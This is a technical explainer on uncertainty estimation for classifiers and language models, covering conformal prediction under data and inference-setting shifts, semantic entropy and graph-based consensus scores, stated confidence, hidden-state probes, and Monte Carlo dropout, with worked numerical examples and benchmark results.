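Rounding raises coverage by less than 1/(n + 1), so coverage is also never far above the target. The model must not have trained on the calibration examples, since it would probably fit them better than new ones and the scores would no longer be exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) therefore assumes that the training data are independent of both the calibration set and the new example.

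The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new examples. Once a team has drawn its 99 calibration examples, its actual coverage is fixed but unknown. Across teams, this coverage follows a beta distribution with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so 86% would not be unusual. With 1,000 calibration examples, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 sufficient for most purposes.

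### A bad model gets large sets

*Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that coverage depends on whether the calibration and test scores are exchangeable, not on whether the model is correct. With a 90% coverage target, even scores that are random noise meet the guarantee, because each label enters the set with a probability of about 90%. The sets then contain an average of nine labels out of ten, or 900 out of a thousand, which makes them useless, whereas a good classifier can reach the same coverage with one or two labels for most inputs.

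The choice of score affects the prediction sets even for a single model. Adaptive prediction sets score a label by adding up the probabilities from the most likely label down to that label. For probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the scores are 0.55, 0.90 and 1.00. Angelopoulos and Bates report that a simpler score, 1 minus the label's probability, gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard groups of inputs too rarely and easy ones too often. The adaptive score is meant to reduce this imbalance. Applying temperature scaling first can also change the sets, but the coverage guarantee still holds if the temperature was fitted on separate data.

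### Average coverage can hide a badly covered group

Suppose a traffic camera takes 80% of its photographs by day and 20% at night. The prediction sets contain the correct label for 95% of the day photographs and 70% of the night ones. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 90%, which meets the 90% target even though three in ten sets omit the correct label at night.

The guarantee is for marginal coverage, the average over all inputs. Conditional coverage would require at least 90% coverage for every input separately. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme example where the prediction sets always contain the true value for one group, which makes up 90% of the population, and never for the remaining 10%.

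If the groups are known in advance, one can fit a separate threshold for each. This form of Mondrian conformal prediction gives every group its own guarantee. At α = 0.1, each group needs at least nine calibration examples, and many more for stable coverage.

The coverage guarantee does not extend to every possible input. When inputs vary continuously, the calibration set almost never contains the exact input being predicted, and without further assumptions, labels at that input could be distributed differently from labels at nearby ones. Conrad, Isaev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Validity*, cite proofs that exact conditional coverage is impossible without assumptions about the data, unless the prediction sets are essentially uninformative.

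### Weighting the calibration data after a shift

If half of the camera's photographs are now taken at night, coverage falls to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 82.5%, even though nothing has changed within either group. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this by weighting each calibration example by the density ratio, which is how common its kind of input is in the new data divided by how common it was in the old. Day photographs get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and night photographs get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

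The new example also gets a weight, which the method attaches to an infinite score because the example's correct label is unknown. If 80 of the 99 calibration photographs were taken by day and 19 at night, the total weight, including that of a new night photograph, is 80 × 0.625 + 20 × 2.5 = 100. The threshold is the smallest score for which the calibration examples scoring at or below it have a combined weight of at least 90.

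Reweighting restores average coverage if the density ratios are correct and each kind of input still has the same distribution of labels as before. If photographs that look the same start to have different labels, reweighting does not help. Reweighting also reduces the effective size of the calibration set. A common measure of that size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 63 for these 99 photographs. When the new inputs are very unlike the old ones, nearly all the weight falls on the infinite score and the prediction set contains every label. Even that set would not contain the correct answer if the cat-and-dog network were given a photograph of a bird.

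Density ratios are easy to compute for day and night but hard to estimate for text. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) convert each prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then train a classifier to distinguish the calibration prompts from a batch of unlabelled new ones. If the two batches are equally large and the classifier gives a calibration prompt a 75% chance of being new, that prompt's weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3. To keep the prediction sets from growing to include every label, they replace the new example's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set.

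Lin and colleagues tested 16 language models on six-option questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects, with a coverage target of 90%. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model fell well short of the target on some pairs, and several fell short on more than half. Weighting raised the median coverage of all 16 models but made the prediction sets modestly larger. Its theoretical guarantee is weaker than the usual one, because the guaranteed coverage is 90% minus a gap that depends on how differently the scores behave on the new prompts. They show that the gap is small if prompts with similar meanings have similar score distributions, but measuring it would require labelled answers from the new subject.

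If the data change gradually, one can instead give more weight to recent calibration examples, as *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes. This does not require a density ratio, but it assumes that recent examples resemble the next one more than older ones do. Coverage can still fall short by an amount that depends on how much the weighted examples differ from the new one.

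### Changing the model's settings

Changing the temperature after the threshold is set can break the guarantee, even when the data stay the same. The logits 4, 2 and 1 from the previous section give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 at a temperature of 1. With a threshold of 0.90, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.10, so it includes the first two. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.98, 0.02 and 0.002. At the same threshold, the set then contains only the first label and misses the second if that is the correct one.

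Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured this effect with eight small language models. They tested 12 combinations of temperature and quantisation (the numerical precision of a model's stored weights). In one set of tests on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, they ran the models at temperature 0.5 with 4-bit weights. Calibrating with the same settings gave a mean coverage of 0.902 against a target of 0.90. Calibrating with other settings gave 0.639 on average and 0.508 in the worst case. The effect varied across models and datasets, and some mismatches raised coverage above the target.

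This failure is easier to repair than a shift in the data because the labelled examples remain valid. A team can run them through the model again with the new settings and compute a new threshold. If the team doesn't know which settings will be used, it can compute a threshold for each and apply the largest. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that this preserves coverage for every setting included in the calibration. However, the prediction sets will often be larger than necessary.

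### Localising the calibration data

Weights can also bring coverage closer to the target for individual inputs. Localised conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration examples near the new input. Simply centring the weights on the new input undermines the usual proof, because the new example is then treated differently from the others and is no longer exchangeable with them.

Randomly localised conformal prediction solves this by drawing a random centre near the new input and weighting all examples by their distance from that centre. Given the centre, the new input follows exactly the distribution the weights define, so the proof for weighted conformal prediction applies and marginal coverage holds. *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects* (2026) instead fixes the centre before using the calibration data. Its guarantee applies to a new case drawn from the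 neighbourhood of that centre.

Conrad and colleagues bound how far the coverage of the randomly localised method can be from the target at a single input. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the error is at most a constant times

h^β + √(log(4/δ) / (n · p_min · h^d))

plus a term that is smaller when there are enough nearby examples. Here h is the width of the neighbourhood, d is the number of input dimensions, β describes how smoothly the distribution of scores changes between inputs, and p_min is the lowest density of data anywhere in the input space. A wide neighbourhood includes examples that behave differently from the new input, which increases the first term. A narrow one contains few examples, which increases the second.

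The result assumes that β and p_min are both above zero, so the scores must change smoothly and no region can be almost empty of data. At the best width, the error shrinks roughly as n^(−β/(2β+d)). If β = 1, halving the error takes about 8 times as many calibration examples with one input dimension and about 4,000 times as many with ten. Localising is therefore impractical for raw images or text unless a much shorter description captures what matters. A better score can make localising unnecessary if the same threshold gives the right coverage for every input. The first term then disappears, and the whole calibration set can be used.

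Local intervals without such a correction may be too narrow. In *ConformaDecompose*, Yapicioglu, Aksoy and colleagues (2026) reweight the calibration data step by step and accept only changes that narrow a numerical prediction's interval. They use the result to explain why the original interval was wide, and they don't claim coverage for the narrower intervals.

### Sets of answers from a language model

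Steps 1 to 4 work for multiple-choice questions because the model can score every option. An open question has unlimited possible answers, so the procedure cannot score them all. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) adds that each token depends on the tokens before it, so applying the method token by token violates exchangeability. Most methods therefore treat a whole question and its answer as one example and build the set from sampled answers. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) calibrates a rule for when to stop sampling, so that the set is likely to contain an acceptable answer.

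Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, draw a fixed number M of answers and group those with the same meaning. An answer's nonconformity score is 1 minus the share of answers in its group, so if 6 of 10 answers agree, each of the six has a score of 0.4. The set keeps the answers that score no higher than a threshold fitted on questions with known answers. It can fail because no sampled answer is acceptable, or because the threshold removes all the acceptable ones:

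P(failure) = P(none sampled) + P(all removed | at least one sampled) × P(at least one sampled)

The threshold controls only the probability that all acceptable answers are removed. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, the model LLaMA-3.1-8B failed to produce an acceptable answer this often:

| Similarity to the reference answer required | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.07% | 0.67% | 0.44% |
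| 0.6 | 4.86% | 3.40% | 2.35% |
| 0.7 | 13.49% | 10.06% | 7.57% |

The definition of an acceptable answer matters more here than the number of samples. Hu and colleagues estimate an upper bound on the failure rate from N calibration questions as (failures + 1)/(N + 1), which counts the new question as a failure. With 20 samples and a required similarity of 0.7, the bound averaged 7.60%. Adding a 10% error rate for the threshold gives a total failure rate of at most 17.6%, so the procedure guarantees at least 82.4% coverage.

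No threshold could bring coverage to 95% in that case, because more than 5% of questions have no acceptable answer among the samples. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, call this limit the minimum achievable risk level. They estimate it as the number of calibration questions with no acceptable sampled answer, divided by n + 1, where n is the total number of calibration questions. With 76 such failures among 999 questions, the estimate is 7.6%. Their rule for choosing the threshold adds one to the failure count, so the lowest risk target it can meet is 7.7%.

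*Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) assigns an infinite score to calibration questions that have no acceptable sample. If more than a fraction α of the questions have infinite scores, the threshold is infinite too, as in the example with n = 8. Returning every label guaranteed coverage in that example, but this procedure can return only the answers it has sampled. Hu and colleagues instead score the reference answer, which is available even when the model never produced it. Their guarantee therefore also assumes that, when sampling succeeds, the score of the best acceptable answer is exchangeable with the scores of the reference answers in the calibration set. Exchangeability of the questions does not ensure this, because a model may phrase or group its own answers differently from the reference.

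In these methods, only the threshold fitting is post-hoc. Sampling happens at inference, and drawing 20 answers per query takes about 20 times as much generation as drawing one.

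## Semantic entropy and hidden-state probes: sampling on every query, or a classifier fitted once

Sampled answers can supply an uncertainty score without a conformal threshold. A language model's answer is more likely to be right if the model gives it ten times out of ten than if it gives ten different answers. Semantic entropy measures this agreement, but it requires extra answers for every query. A hidden-state probe avoids this sampling by scoring each query from activations that the model computes anyway.

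### Doubt about wording and doubt about meaning

A language model assigns a probability to each exact string of tokens. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France replies "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.3 and "The capital is Paris" with 0.2. When asked where an obscure painter was born, it names three different towns with the same probabilities. The entropy over strings is 1.03 nats in both cases (a nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), but it comes entirely from the choice of phrasing for the capital and from doubt about the fact for the painter.

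Length also distorts an answer's probability. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.81 and a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35. Averaging the log probability over the tokens corrects for length, but rewordings of the same answer still count as different answers.

### Clustering answers by mutual entailment

Semantic entropy computes the entropy over meanings instead of strings. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, give a version that needs nothing but the text of the answers:

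1. Sample M answers to the same question, typically five or ten, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
2. Compare the answers in pairs with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a separate and much smaller network that classifies whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither.
3. Put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other.
4. Let p_k be the share of answers in cluster k, and compute U = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k.

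Entailment has to hold in both directions because a more specific answer entails a vaguer one. For example, "March 1912" entails "1912", but not the other way around.

Suppose ten answers fall into clusters of 6, 3 and 1. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10 = 2.30.

If all ten answers name the same wrong town, they form one cluster with a share of 1 and the semantic entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. Sampling more answers does not help if the model keeps repeating the mistake. Semantic entropy therefore detects errors when the sampled answers differ in meaning, but misses errors the model makes consistently, for example because its training data repeated a common misconception.

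The score also describes the question, not a particular answer. The user usually sees a separate answer generated at a low temperature. If ten sampled answers form clusters of 6, 3 and 1, the score is 0.90 whether the answer shown matches the cluster of six or the cluster of one.

Ou and colleagues describe a variant that weights the clusters by the probabilities the model assigned to the sampled answers. This uses more information than counting the answers in each cluster, but it requires token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold.

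### The original experiments

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). They tested it on TriviaQA and CoQA (a set of conversational questions about a passage) with OPT models of up to 30 billion parameters. It separated right from wrong answers better than entropy over strings did.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues extended the tests in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (2024) to six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five sets of questions, on subjects including trivia, biomedicine and simple arithmetic. Over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy over strings. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave 0.70, and a classifier trained on hidden states to predict correctness gave 0.69. These models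 are now several generations old, so the size of the advantage is weak evidence about current ones.

### Deg and EigV: entailment as a matter of degree

Clustering reduces the NLI model's probabilities to a yes-or-no decision on each pair of answers. It also makes the score coarse. Five answers can form only seven combinations of cluster sizes (all five together, four and one, three and two, and so on), so semantic entropy computed from counts can take only seven values, and many questions tie.

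Deg and EigV keep the entailment probabilities. Both start from a table S with one row and one column per answer. The entry S_ij is the average of the probability that answer i entails answer j and the probability that j entails i. The table describes a network in which each answer is a point and S_ij is the strength of the link between answers i and j.

Deg, named after the degree matrix of such a network, is 1 minus the average of all M² entries:

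U_Deg = 1 − (1/M²) Σ_i Σ_j S_ij

EigV comes from the network's eigenvalues. Let D be the diagonal matrix whose entries are the row sums of S, and let λ₁, …, λ_M be the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2). Then

U_EigV = Σ_i max(0, 1 − λ_i)

If answers entail each other completely or not at all, each cluster contributes one eigenvalue of 0 and the other eigenvalues are 1, so EigV equals the number of clusters. With partial entailment, EigV becomes a fractional count of meanings.

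| Ten answers split into | Semantic entropy | Deg | EigV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 3 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 3 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 3 |
| ten different meanings | 2.30 | 0.90 | 10 |

In these clear-cut cases, EigV is the least informative score because it ignores cluster sizes. The graph-based scores have an advantage when answers partly agree. Suppose two samples are "1912" and "March 1912", and the entailment probability is 1 in one direction and 0 in the other, which makes the link between them 0.5. Semantic entropy puts them in separate clusters and returns 0.69 nats, the same as for two contradictory dates. Deg is 0.25, halfway between its values for full agreement (0) and no agreement (0.5), and EigV is 1.33, between its values for one meaning (1) and two (2).

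None of this helps with ten identical wrong answers. Deg is then 0 and EigV is 1, the lowest values they can take.

### A comparison of 21 methods

Ou and colleagues, whose survey groups semantic entropy, Deg and EigV as "consensus-based", tested 21 methods in June 2026 on trivia questions from TriviaQA, school mathematics problems from GSM8K and Python programming tasks from HumanEval. They used Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and the far larger DeepSeek-V3, which they accessed through its commercial interface.

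The models answered directly in one setting and wrote out their reasoning first in the other. Sixteen methods ran in both settings, and five more, which analyse the reasoning steps, ran only in the second. Of the seven metrics, AUROC and two related measures assess ranking, while ECE, the Brier score and the largest gap in any confidence bin assess calibration. The seventh tracks the error rate among the remaining answers as a user discards the most uncertain ones.

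Deg and EigV had the best average rank in both settings, but the ranks cover only the small Qwen3 and Llama models, and the order changes greatly from test to test. This table gives some of the AUROCs. "Sequence probability" is the probability of the whole answer. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. The last column uses the confidence that the model states as a number.

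| Test | Deg | Semantic entropy | Sequence probability | P(True) | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B, direct | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 3B, direct | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 3B, reasoning | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
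| HumanEval, Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

When Qwen3-4B answered trivia questions directly, sequence probability and P(True) ranked its answers better than Deg, without repeated sampling. When the model reasoned first, sequence probability's score fell from 0.85 to 0.65. A chain of reasoning adds many tokens whose probabilities depend on style and length, and these outweigh the few tokens that carry the answer. Sampling methods improved with reasoning, and semantic entropy rose six places in the overall ranking.

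On Llama 3.2 3B, P(True) ranked answers no better than chance. It relies on the model to assess its own answers, which this small model seems unable to do, whereas Deg only requires the answers to vary.

No method did well on code. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the AUROCs are uncertain by about five points, but the sampling methods look no better than guessing. An NLI model trained on ordinary sentences probably cannot detect when two differently written programs do the same thing. Running both programs on the same inputs would be a better test of agreement.

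The experiment tested DeepSeek-V3 with only seven of the methods, and only on direct answers, because its interface exposes no internal signals. On GSM8K, BSDetector reached an AUROC of 0.81 and Deg 0.68. BSDetector computes confidence as a weighted average of two scores. Agreement between the answer and the other samples counts for 70%, and the model's verdict on its own answer counts for 30%, with 1 for correct, 0.5 for not sure and 0 for incorrect. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times but then judges it incorrect, the confidence is therefore 0.7 instead of 1. On TriviaQA, the best of the seven methods reached an AUROC of only 0.58, so the advantage of Deg and EigV on small models did not carry over to the strongest model in the experiment.

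The overall ranks have another problem, which shows in AUARC, the average accuracy of the answers that remain as a user discards more and more of the uncertain ones. A random ranking gives an AUARC equal to the model's accuracy. On GSM8K with direct answers from Qwen3-4B, Deg has an AUROC of 0.52, close to random, and an AUARC of 4%, so about 4% of the answers must have been right. P(True) has an AUARC of 38% in the same row. If only 4% of answers are right, even a perfect ranking gives an AUARC of just 17%, so P(True) must have been scored on a more accurate set of answers. A method can therefore score better on metrics that depend on accuracy because of the prompt used with it. AUROC is less affected, so it is the safer column to use.

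Ou and colleagues also found that larger models within a family gave more accurate answers and had lower average uncertainty. This doesn't establish their conclusion that larger models tend to be better calibrated, because calibration depends on how closely the decline in uncertainty matches the rise in accuracy. A model whose answers vary less has lower semantic entropy whether those answers are right or wrong.

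### Asking the model for its confidence

The cheapest alternative to sampling is to ask. The prompt requests an answer together with a number, such as "Confidence: 80". This works with any model that follows instructions and adds only a few tokens. (One can also train a model to state better numbers, which is a training-time method.)

Simply asking a small model for its confidence works badly. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.2 3B in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*. On GSM8K, the model stated an average confidence of 98.8% but got only 65% of the problems right. The AUROC was 0.55, because confidence scores that are almost always 99% or 100% give a user little basis for ranking answers.

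Better prompts narrow the gap. Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that use only a model's text. Their main tests used 500 questions from each of three open-ended collections: TriviaQA, CoQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The models were two sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. One of the prompts asks for several candidate answers with probabilities that must add up to 1, including a share for "none of the above". The averages over the twelve combinations of model and dataset were:

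| Method | Answers generated per question | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence in one answer | 1 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Stated probabilities for several candidates | 1 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Semantic entropy | 6 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Deg | 6 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over samples | 5 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Stated probabilities, averaged over samples | 5 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

(The sampling methods needed five varied answers and one low-temperature answer to show the user.)

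Prompting a model to give probabilities for several candidate answers in a single response worked about as well as semantic entropy, with a sixth of the generation. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models cannot report their own uncertainty. The prompt probably helps because it makes the model compare alternatives before giving a number. The improvement was largest where overconfidence was worst. Qwen3-4B answered only about a quarter of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and the prompt cut its ECE from 0.64 to 0.20.

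Sampling still helped, since averaging the stated confidence over five responses improved both columns. Agreement between responses and stated confidence catch different errors. A model can repeat a wrong answer five times with low confidence, or state high confidence in one response and give a different answer in the next.

The strongest methods in the comparison combine such signals. When a model's confidence in an answer and its incompatible rivals adds up to more than 1, DiNCo divides the confidence in the answer by that total. For example, if a model gives one town 0.9 and another town 0.8 when asked about each, the corrected confidence in the first is 0.9/1.7 = 0.53. DiNCo then averages this figure with the agreement among samples. It reached an AUROC of 0.82. SteerConf repeats the question under prompts that encourage different degrees of caution and checks whether the answers and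 confidence scores stay stable. It had the highest average AUROC, 0.83, but it made GPT-5-mini far too cautious, with an ECE of 0.44 on CoQA, where the model was right 96% of the time.

Plain averaging can cause a milder form of the same problem. GPT-5-mini's stated confidence on CoQA had an ECE of 0.01 from a single response and 0.11 after averaging over five. When nearly every answer is right, an occasional stray sample lowers confidence without indicating an error.

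The ECE figures for semantic entropy and Deg deserve less weight than their AUROCs because they partly depend on the conversion from scores to confidences, which Wang and Zhang tuned on 50 examples from each dataset.

### When sequence probability is enough

Hobelsberger and colleagues also measured sequence probability and the average similarity between sampled answers. They added CoCoA, which multiplies the negative log probability of an answer by its average dissimilarity to ten other samples. The AUROCs for Llama 3.2 3B were:

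| Questions | Stated confidence | Similarity of 5 samples | Sequence probability | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 0.65 | – | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| SQuAD (find the answer in a passage) | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GSM8K | 0.55 | – | 0.84 | 0.79 |

Sequence probability matched or beat the methods that need more compute on everything except the yes-or-no questions, where it was close behind. This conflicts with the 21-method comparison, in which it scored only 0.60 on the same trivia collection with a Llama 3.2 model of the same size. The experiments used different prompts and sampling settings, and either could change how much an answer's probability depends on its phrasing. If a prompt produces only a name, the phrasing can vary little, so the probability mostly reflects doubt about the fact. A team with access to token probabilities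 should therefore test sequence probability on its own prompts before using sampling.

The prompt also affects the answers. On TriviaQA, Hobelsberger and colleagues measured 50% accuracy when the model had to state a confidence along with its answer, and 61% when it did not. A better uncertainty score is not worth an eleven-point drop in accuracy.

If all the samples agree, CoCoA's dissimilarity term is 0 and so is the product, however improbable the answer was. Ten identical wrong answers therefore receive the lowest possible uncertainty, even when their token probabilities are low. Hobelsberger and colleagues suggest a more cautious rule that takes the larger of the two uncertainties, after putting them on a common scale. This rule would flag such an answer but would also flag more correct ones.

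### Predicting the entropy from hidden states

While a language model processes text, each layer produces a hidden state for every token, a list of several thousand numbers that later layers use to predict what comes next. Kossen, Han and colleagues asked in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) whether these numbers already indicate how much the model's answers would vary. Their probe works like this:

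1. Collect a set of questions. They need no reference answers.
2. For each question, sample about ten answers and compute the semantic entropy.
3. Choose a cut-off that divides the entropies into a high group and a low group, each as uniform as possible.
4. Run the model once more on each question and store the hidden state h at a chosen layer and token.
5. Fit a logistic regression, σ(w·h + b), that predicts from h whether the entropy was high.

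At inference, the model answers once, and the probe multiplies the hidden state by the fitted weights w and adds up the results. This takes 4,096 multiplications for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, while generating a single token takes billions. The hidden state can come from the last token of the question or from a token near the end of the answer. With the former, the score is available before the model has written anything.

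A hidden-state probe requires sampling only when it is fitted. With 2,000 training questions and ten samples each, the team generates 20,000 answers. Semantic entropy would require as many for the first 2,000 user queries, and ten more for each query after that.

The probe reads the model's hidden states without altering them, so the model's answers stay the same. Because the probe is trained to predict semantic entropy, it also fails on questions where the model repeats one wrong answer. These questions enter the training set with an entropy of 0, and the probe learns to rate them as certain.

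A correctness probe uses the same hidden states but learns from labels marking each answer right or wrong. In principle it can learn to flag consistent mistakes, because its labels record them. However, it needs reference answers, and it may pick up features that correlate with errors in one set of questions but not in another. For example, if a model knows football well and chemistry poorly, a probe trained on its answers to both may learn to treat chemistry terms as a sign of error.

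### Do probes work on new tasks?

Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict either semantic entropy or correctness, then tested them on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of questions. The correctness probes did at least as well on familiar kinds, but the semantic entropy probes did better on unfamiliar ones. This suggests that hidden states encode semantic entropy more consistently across kinds of questions than they encode correctness. Computing semantic entropy from sampled answers was still more accurate than predicting it with a probe.

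Orgad, Toker and colleagues found a similar limit for correctness probes in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024). Probes that detected errors well on one dataset often failed on another, and they transferred mainly between tasks that require similar skills. The scores from a probe trained on trivia are therefore weak evidence about a model's answers to legal questions until the probe has been tested on legal questions.

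More detailed labels may help probes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes on long answers in which an automatic fact-checker had marked each invented name, date or citation. For Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. They also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, although their training labels covered only named entities. Long answers put semantic entropy at a disadvantage, because two whole biographies almost never entail each other and must first be split into separate claims. The result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that sampling beats probes trained to imitate it on short answers.

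The comparison of 21 methods included no hidden-state probes, so its ranking does not show whether Deg or a well-trained probe would do better on the same questions.

### What each method requires

| | Semantic entropy, Deg, EigV | Semantic entropy probe | Correctness probe | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work before use | None | Sample answers to training questions and fit a classifier | Generate and mark answers, then fit a classifier | Write and test a prompt |
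| Extra generation per query | Five to ten answers | None | None | A few tokens, or several candidates |
| Correctness labels | None | None | One per training answer | None |
| Access to the model | Text only | Hidden states | Hidden states | Text only |

Converting any of these scores into calibrated probabilities, for example through Platt scaling, requires some labelled answers. The table includes only the labelled answers needed for ranking.

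Sampling methods also have to check the answers for entailment. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so Deg and EigV need 90 runs of the NLI model, one in each direction for every pair. Semantic entropy can use fewer runs by comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing cluster. The NLI model is small, and a server can generate the ten answers in parallel, so the user may wait only slightly longer even though the total computation is many times greater.

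The choice often depends on access to the model's hidden states. A company that uses a closed model through a commercial API cannot read them, so it has to sample several answers or ask the model how confident it is. The model's provider can fit a probe and offer the score to its customers, and anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can also fit one.

A probe is also specific to the network it was fitted on. Fine-tuning changes the hidden states, and another model's hidden states may have a different length, so the team has to check the probe after every update and often sample answers to the training questions again. Semantic entropy needs no refitting for a new model, so it is easier to use in a service that changes models every few months or handles only a few thousand queries between changes.

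## Monte Carlo dropout and uncertainty-weighted attention: random passes at inference

Sampling several answers works only for models that generate text. An image classifier returns the same probabilities every time for the same photograph, so any variation has to come from inside the network. Monte Carlo dropout creates this variation by switching off random units on each pass.

Dropout began as a training technique against overfitting. For every training example, each unit in the chosen layers outputs zero with probability p, the dropout rate, and the outputs of the remaining units grow by a factor of 1/(1 − p) to keep the average the same. Since any unit may be missing, the network cannot depend too heavily on particular combinations of units. Practitioners normally turn dropout off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on:

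1. Draw a random mask that decides which units are off, and run the input through the network.
2. Repeat with new masks until there are T outputs, typically between 10 and 100.
3. Use the average output as the prediction.
4. Use the variance of the outputs as the uncertainty or, for a classifier, the mutual information between prediction and mask.

If four passes predict 4.1, 3.7, 4.6 and 3.6, the prediction is 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.39.

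Gal and Ghahramani (2015) introduced Monte Carlo dropout in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* and tested it on a digit classifier, using a handwritten 1 rotated in twelve steps. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. For the two images classified as 5, the probability of that class varied widely over 100 passes, so the spread signalled an error that a single softmax output could have hidden.

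### Random masks as samples from a posterior

The justification for the method is Bayesian. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights instead of one setting. The posterior is this distribution after taking the training data into account, and an ideal prediction averages over all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a network of useful size, so Gal and Ghahramani replace the posterior with a simpler distribution q. If M is a layer's trained weight matrix, a sample from q is

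W = M · diag(z), where each z_j is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise

This is the same layer with random inputs dropped. Fitting q means minimising its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Up to a constant, that divergence equals

−E_q[log p(Y | X, W)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term is the log loss averaged over random masks, which dropout training estimates by drawing a new mask for each example. The second term is approximately weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. Ordinary training with dropout and weight decay therefore already fits q, and each pass at test time draws one set of weights from it.

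On each of ten regression datasets, Gal and Ghahramani's method reached a higher log-likelihood than two other Bayesian approximations. It needs no extra parameters. The passes can run in parallel, but T passes still require T times the computation of one.

### The dropout rate sets the spread

A posterior should narrow as data accumulate. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked through a case where the dropout distribution does not. Their network adds up K units that each contribute a weight w, and it learns to predict the average ȳ of some data. With dropout rate p, the best weight is w = ȳ / (K(1 − p) + p), and the variance across passes is

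K p(1 − p) ȳ² / (K(1 − p) + p)²

Neither the number of training examples nor the noise in the data appears in the formula. The formula was checked with 500 units and 3,200 examples that averaged 10. The last column below adds the standard error of the mean, which is how uncertain one should be about the average after seeing that many examples.

| Dropout rate | Standard deviation of the data | Standard deviation across passes | Standard error of the mean |
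|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

Raising the dropout rate nearly doubles the spread, but increasing the noise tenfold hardly changes it. The formula also makes the spread proportional to ȳ, so the estimated uncertainty is ten times as large for a value of 100 as for a value of 10. In a larger nonlinear network trained to predict a noisy constant, the result depended on whether the last layer had a bias term (a constant added to the output). With a bias term, the network learned the constant in the bias, set its weights to zero, and showed no uncertainty.

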